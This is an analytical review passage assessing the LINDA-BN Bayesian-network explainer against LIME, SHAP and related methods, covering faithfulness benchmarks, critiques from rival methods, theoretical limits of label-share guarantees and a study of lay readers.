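The softmax baseline also requires the model's probabilities, but a bank that buys credit decisions from a vendor may receive only "approve" or "reject". In that case, the share of nearby samples with the same label may be the best available indicator of the model's uncertainty, although the bank could calculate that share without a Bayesian network.

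## How LINDA-BN compares with LIME, SHAP and similar explainers

Moreira and colleagues claim that LINDA-BN, unlike LIME and SHAP, shows why a feature mattered and warns when a prediction may be wrong. Their evidence is four predictions from the diabetes data, each shown with its LINDA-BN network, LIME weights and SHAP values. They did not measure how faithfully each explainer described the black box, whether repeated runs gave the same explanation, or whether users made better decisions with one explainer than with another. They note that the field has no standard measures for evaluating explainers.

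### The four cases

One of the cases is a correct diabetes prediction under Rule 1, where LIME and SHAP also emphasized features that favored the diabetes label. Two others are misclassifications, one under Rule 2 and one under Rule 3. According to the paper, LIME and SHAP do not make it clear that the prediction in the Rule 3 case is wrong.

The remaining case falls under Rule 4. The text describes it as a false positive, but the caption describes it as a correct classification and a true positive. If the caption is right, LINDA-BN gave a false alarm, and the lack of a warning from LIME and SHAP was not a disadvantage. Rule 4 covered both true and false positives in the diabetes results, so the reported percentages do not show which description is correct.

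LIME and SHAP were not designed to detect errors. However, SHAP's feature contributions and the average prediction add up to the model's output, which shows how close the case was to the decision threshold. Neither the side-by-side comparison nor the tests of the four rules check LINDA-BN's warning against that output.

The paper also cites earlier work showing that LIME's explanations vary with the random samples and the size of the neighborhood. LINDA-BN could have the same problem, because it also draws random samples and requires the user to choose ε. Four single runs are not enough to show how serious the problem is.

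### Signed contributions

LIME and SHAP give each feature a signed number. In the toy loan example, SHAP gives −0.30 for low income and −0.20 for high debt, so the applicant can see that both hurt the application and that low income hurt it more. A LINDA-BN graph shows only that income and debt are connected to the decision.

The probability tables can also show how the effect of debt varies with income, which is the best argument for the claim that LINDA-BN explains why a feature mattered. But they can do this only if the search includes arrows from both debt and income into the class variable, and BIC penalizes the larger table this requires.

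It is hard to get a signed contribution from LINDA-BN's tables. LINDA-BN samples evenly around a feature's original value and splits the samples into bins at the quartiles, so the original value lies almost exactly on the border between the two middle bins and falls into one or the other by chance. In the earlier two-feature example, 68% of all samples got class 1, compared with 57.5% in the bin just below the input's x₁ and 82.5% in the bin just above. Depending on the draw, x₁ would therefore appear to lower the probability of class 1 by 10.5 points or raise it by 14.5. A reader can recover the direction by comparing the outer bins, where the share rises from 32.5% to 99.5%, but that takes more work than reading a plus or minus sign.

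LIME and SHAP can also use the black box's probabilities, whereas LINDA-BN uses only its labels. Suppose lowering a patient's glucose reduces the predicted probability of diabetes from 0.95 to 0.85. LIME and SHAP can register the change, but LINDA-BN records "diabetes" both times. Far from a decision boundary, the labels therefore provide almost no information about how the features affect the prediction.

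### A test on transparent models

Four of LINDA-BN's six designers later tested it against other explainers in *Through the looking glass* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023). They used models simple enough that one can see which features each model relies on. For classification, they trained a decision tree, a logistic regression and a naive Bayes classifier on each of seven datasets, making 21 models. They compared LINDA-BN with LIME, SHAP and ACV (Active Coalition of Variables). ACV looks for the smallest set of features sufficient to keep a prediction the same with high probability.

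For a decision tree, the truly important features were those on the path the input took through the tree. For a logistic regression, they were the features with the largest coefficients, and for naive Bayes, those whose values best separated the two classes. The researchers then measured three things:

- Precision is the share of the features picked by the explainer that were truly important.
- Recall is the share of the truly important features that the explainer picked.
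- Rank correlation compares the explainer's ordering of all the features with the model's own. It is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

LINDA-BN does not produce a list of important features, so Velmurugan and colleagues derived one from its network. They defined a feature's impact as

|Pr(Class = c) − Pr(Class = c | xᵢ)|,

the change in the probability of the predicted label c once the feature's value is known. They averaged the impacts over five networks for each input. The table gives simple averages of their results across the 21 models.

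| Explainer | Precision | Recall | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| ACV | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| LINDA-BN | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

LINDA-BN's rank correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.13, so its ordering of the features was close to random for every model. Its recall was high because it often picked nearly all the features. On the Nursery data, which have 27 features, it had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.04 for all three models. Always picking all 27 would give the same scores if only one feature were truly important.

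This happens when the labels do not change within the sampled neighborhood. Every feature then has an impact of zero, so they all tie for first place. This is especially likely with datasets like Nursery, whose features are all yes-or-no variables coded as 1 or 0. With ε = 0.1, sampling can lower a 1 only to 0.9, so a decision tree that splits at 0.5 will never change its label.

Velmurugan and colleagues take such a network to mean that the user can have strong confidence in the prediction. But Rule 2 treats a prediction as incorrect if no feature changes the class probability at all. The three Nursery models had an accuracy of 1.00, so Rule 2 would have rejected many correct predictions. This supports the suspicion that the original experiments did not apply the rule as written.

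The test is somewhat unfair to LINDA-BN. Velmurugan and colleagues stress that reducing a network to a list of features oversimplifies it, and that LINDA-BN was not designed for this. If they used the preprint's sampling and bins, they also calculated each continuous feature's impact from one of the two middle bins, where it usually appears smallest. But the results are still relevant to the original claim that the network shows which features contributed to a prediction. A logistic regression's coefficients measure how strongly the model responds to small changes in each feature, and a local explainer should be able to detect this. LINDA-BN's rank correlation for those models never exceeded 0.06.

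The researchers recommend LINDA-BN for debugging models and judging a model's confidence, but they did not test it for either use. They do not recommend it for attributing a prediction to features. LIME's precision was only 0.06 for naive Bayes on two of the datasets, and SHAP often missed important features. The researchers acknowledge that good scores for LIME and SHAP on simple models do not guarantee good explanations of complex ones.

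### Objections from a rival method

Nimmy, Hussain and colleagues (2023) criticize LINDA-BN more harshly in *An optimized Belief-Rule-Based (BRB) approach*. They wanted to predict the risk that an industrial asset would fail over 50 periods, using 23 features such as pressure, vibration and fatigue. Standard LINDA-BN cannot handle data that change over time, so they added a graph of causal links between the features and a simulation of how the features' values change.

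Nimmy and colleagues report that the order of the features affected the result. "Stability" had an influence of 94.2% and "workload" 92.4%, but when the two swapped places in the input, their percentages swapped too. The difference is only 1.8 points, but a feature's position should not matter at all. The exact swap suggests that the percentages depended on the features' positions rather than the features themselves. A fresh random sample would be unlikely to reproduce both percentages, so the cause may be a fixed sequence of random numbers, a labeling error or a rule for breaking ties between arrows. Nimmy and colleagues do not identify the cause, which could lie in their modifications. The result is also harder to interpret because LINDA-BN itself produces probabilities and arrows, not "influence" percentages.

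Nimmy and colleagues also removed "pressure" from the features, and the influence of "trapping" rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. Both figures could be correct, though they ask which one is. In the toy loan example, SHAP gives high debt a share of −0.20. If the lender drops income from the model and predicts from debt alone, the average prediction is still 0.60 and the prediction for high debt is 0.45, so debt's share becomes −0.15. The explanation changes because the model has changed. To show a fault in the explainer, Nimmy and colleagues would have to show that the black box's reliance on "trapping" stayed the same.

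They object that LINDA-BN does not show polarity, meaning whether a feature counts for or against the prediction. This is a fair criticism of the graph. They also object that LINDA-BN does not scale to large datasets and can display all the features only if there are about 30 or fewer. The Markov blanket is meant to solve the display problem, but it does not reduce the computation needed to search for a network.

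Nimmy and colleagues were promoting an alternative, a system of if-then rules whose conclusions carry degrees of belief. They compared it with LINDA-BN, LIME and SHAP on a checklist of 18 requirements that they compiled and scored themselves. One requirement is that the system be a "glass box", which rules out any post hoc explainer by definition. Another is that the system capture the connections between features. They scored standard LINDA-BN as failing this one, even though earlier in the same paper they recommend it over LIME because it captures those connections. The checklist is therefore weak evidence against LINDA-BN. The swapped percentages are a more serious problem and would be easy to check on the original code.

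### Two similar designs

Other researchers have built explainers around Bayesian networks and compared them with LIME or SHAP. *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) explains graph neural networks, which make predictions about items, or nodes, connected in a network, such as accounts that rate one another. It randomly replaces some nodes' features with the average across all nodes and records which predictions change significantly. It then uses independence tests to discard irrelevant nodes and learns a Bayesian network by hill climbing with the BIC score, as LINDA-BN does.

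Unlike LINDA-BN, it lets the user forbid arrows out of the prediction, which removes the ambiguity over their direction. It also gives each variable only two values when explaining the classification of a whole graph, so a prediction with six parents needs 64 probabilities, compared with 4,096 for LINDA-BN's four bins.

Vu and Thai tested PGM-Explainer on six artificial datasets in which they knew which nodes determined the correct label. Its accuracy in finding those nodes ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, and it was at least slightly more accurate than SHAP and GNNExplainer, an explainer built for graph neural networks, on all six. The largest gap was on a dataset designed so that no single neighbor could reveal the label, where PGM-Explainer scored 0.95, SHAP 0.74 and GNNExplainer 0.61. This supports LINDA-BN's general idea that a Bayesian network can capture combinations of features that additive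 explanations miss.

The other results are less direct. On two networks of Bitcoin traders, 87% and 83% of the top three accounts in PGM-Explainer's explanations counted as correct, compared with 54% and 61% for SHAP. But an account counted as correct if its rating of the target was not negative, which does not prove that the model used that account. Ten people also rated explanations for 48 images of handwritten digits and preferred PGM-Explainer's. They judged which parts of an image seemed important, but a model may rely on other parts.

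*LaPLACE* (Minn, 2023) is closer to LINDA-BN because it explains classifiers of tabular data. It generates altered copies of an input by drawing values according to their frequencies in the training data, so a copy of a diabetes patient's record would have a realistic whole number of pregnancies. But drawing each feature from its own distribution can still produce unrealistic combinations, and values from the whole dataset may lie far from the input. LaPLACE then uses conditional independence tests to find the Markov blanket and learns a network from only the features in it.

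Minn compared LaPLACE with LIME and SHAP on two datasets, using 5,000 altered copies, far more than LINDA-BN's default of 300. Three types of classifier made predictions using only the features each explainer selected. On simulated data about intensive care patients, a random forest reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.981 with LaPLACE's features, 0.959 with SHAP's and 0.945 with LIME's. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, all three classifiers scored 1.000 with LaPLACE's features. LaPLACE also selected features more consistently across explanations.

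These scores show that the features were good predictors, not that the black box relied on them. The intensive-care data came from a Bayesian network, which may favor an explainer that fits one. The perfect COMPAS scores are suspicious, since Velmurugan and colleagues' classifiers were only 71% to 73% accurate on their version of the data. One of the features in Minn's version may have revealed the outcome being predicted.

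Neither paper cites or tests LINDA-BN. Their results are evidence for Bayesian networks as explanations, but they do not apply to LINDA-BN, which uses different samples, bins and search rules.

### What a label share can guarantee

Unlike a plain LIME or SHAP explanation, LINDA-BN gives the user an estimate of how often nearby inputs get the same label. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, provide a theoretical reason to want such information. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some model behavior on other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. They prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because a deep enough tree can match any labels on a finite set of other points and still produce the same SHAP values. If the user knows that the tree's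 depth is limited, the explanation becomes informative.

Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with information about the model's complexity or robustness. LINDA-BN's label share is information about robustness, but their results on anchors suggest that it is not enough, because anchors provide similar information. An anchor explanation consists of a box around the input and the share of points in the box that get the same label as the input. LINDA-BN estimates this share from its samples, using a box of width 2ε in each dimension.

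They prove that an anchor is uninformative for trees of any depth unless exactly 100% of its box shares the input's label. If the share is 93%, any particular neighbor could belong to the other 7%, and a deep tree could arrange those exceptions in any pattern. A share of 100% would settle the label of every point in the box, but sampling cannot establish it. Even if all 300 samples get the same label, the user can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 1% of the box has a different one.

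This standard is strict because it requires that the user be able to rule something out with certainty. A doctor may be satisfied to know that at least 99% of small random changes would leave the diagnosis the same, and the label share can support that claim. But it cannot show the effect of one specific change, such as a slightly lower glucose reading, unless the doctor also knows that the model is simple or that its output changes slowly with its inputs. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging code, but they warn against relying on them in high-risk decisions.

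### Whether lay readers can follow the network

Velmurugan and colleagues warn that understanding LINDA-BN's networks requires statistical knowledge that an expert in another field may not have. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín offer some encouragement in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, a 2025 study of 124 people whom they did not screen for prior knowledge. But the participants saw part of a well-known car insurance network, not one that LINDA-BN had learned from a black box's labels.

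The participants read a short introduction to Bayesian networks, watched a video and took a five-question quiz. Each then saw a scenario in which some facts about a driver were known and the network predicted another variable. They saw the prediction first without an explanation and then with one, and rated both. The explanation described in sentences how each piece of evidence changed the probabilities along the way to the prediction. Most participants understood the basic ideas, and the explanations significantly improved their reported understanding and trust. Because everyone saw the explained version second, some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the scenario.

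The study provides only modest support for showing LINDA-BN's networks to lay people. Babakov and colleagues tested the benefit of adding sentences to a network, but LINDA-BN does not yet produce sentences. They also left explaining away out of the introduction because they thought it might be too difficult for the general public, yet this is how features interact in the common-effect structures that Rule 1 relies on. Finally, one quiz question required participants to read an arrow from smoking to lung cancer as a direct cause. That is reasonable for a network built to represent causes, but LINDA-BN's designers warn against reading its arrows this way.
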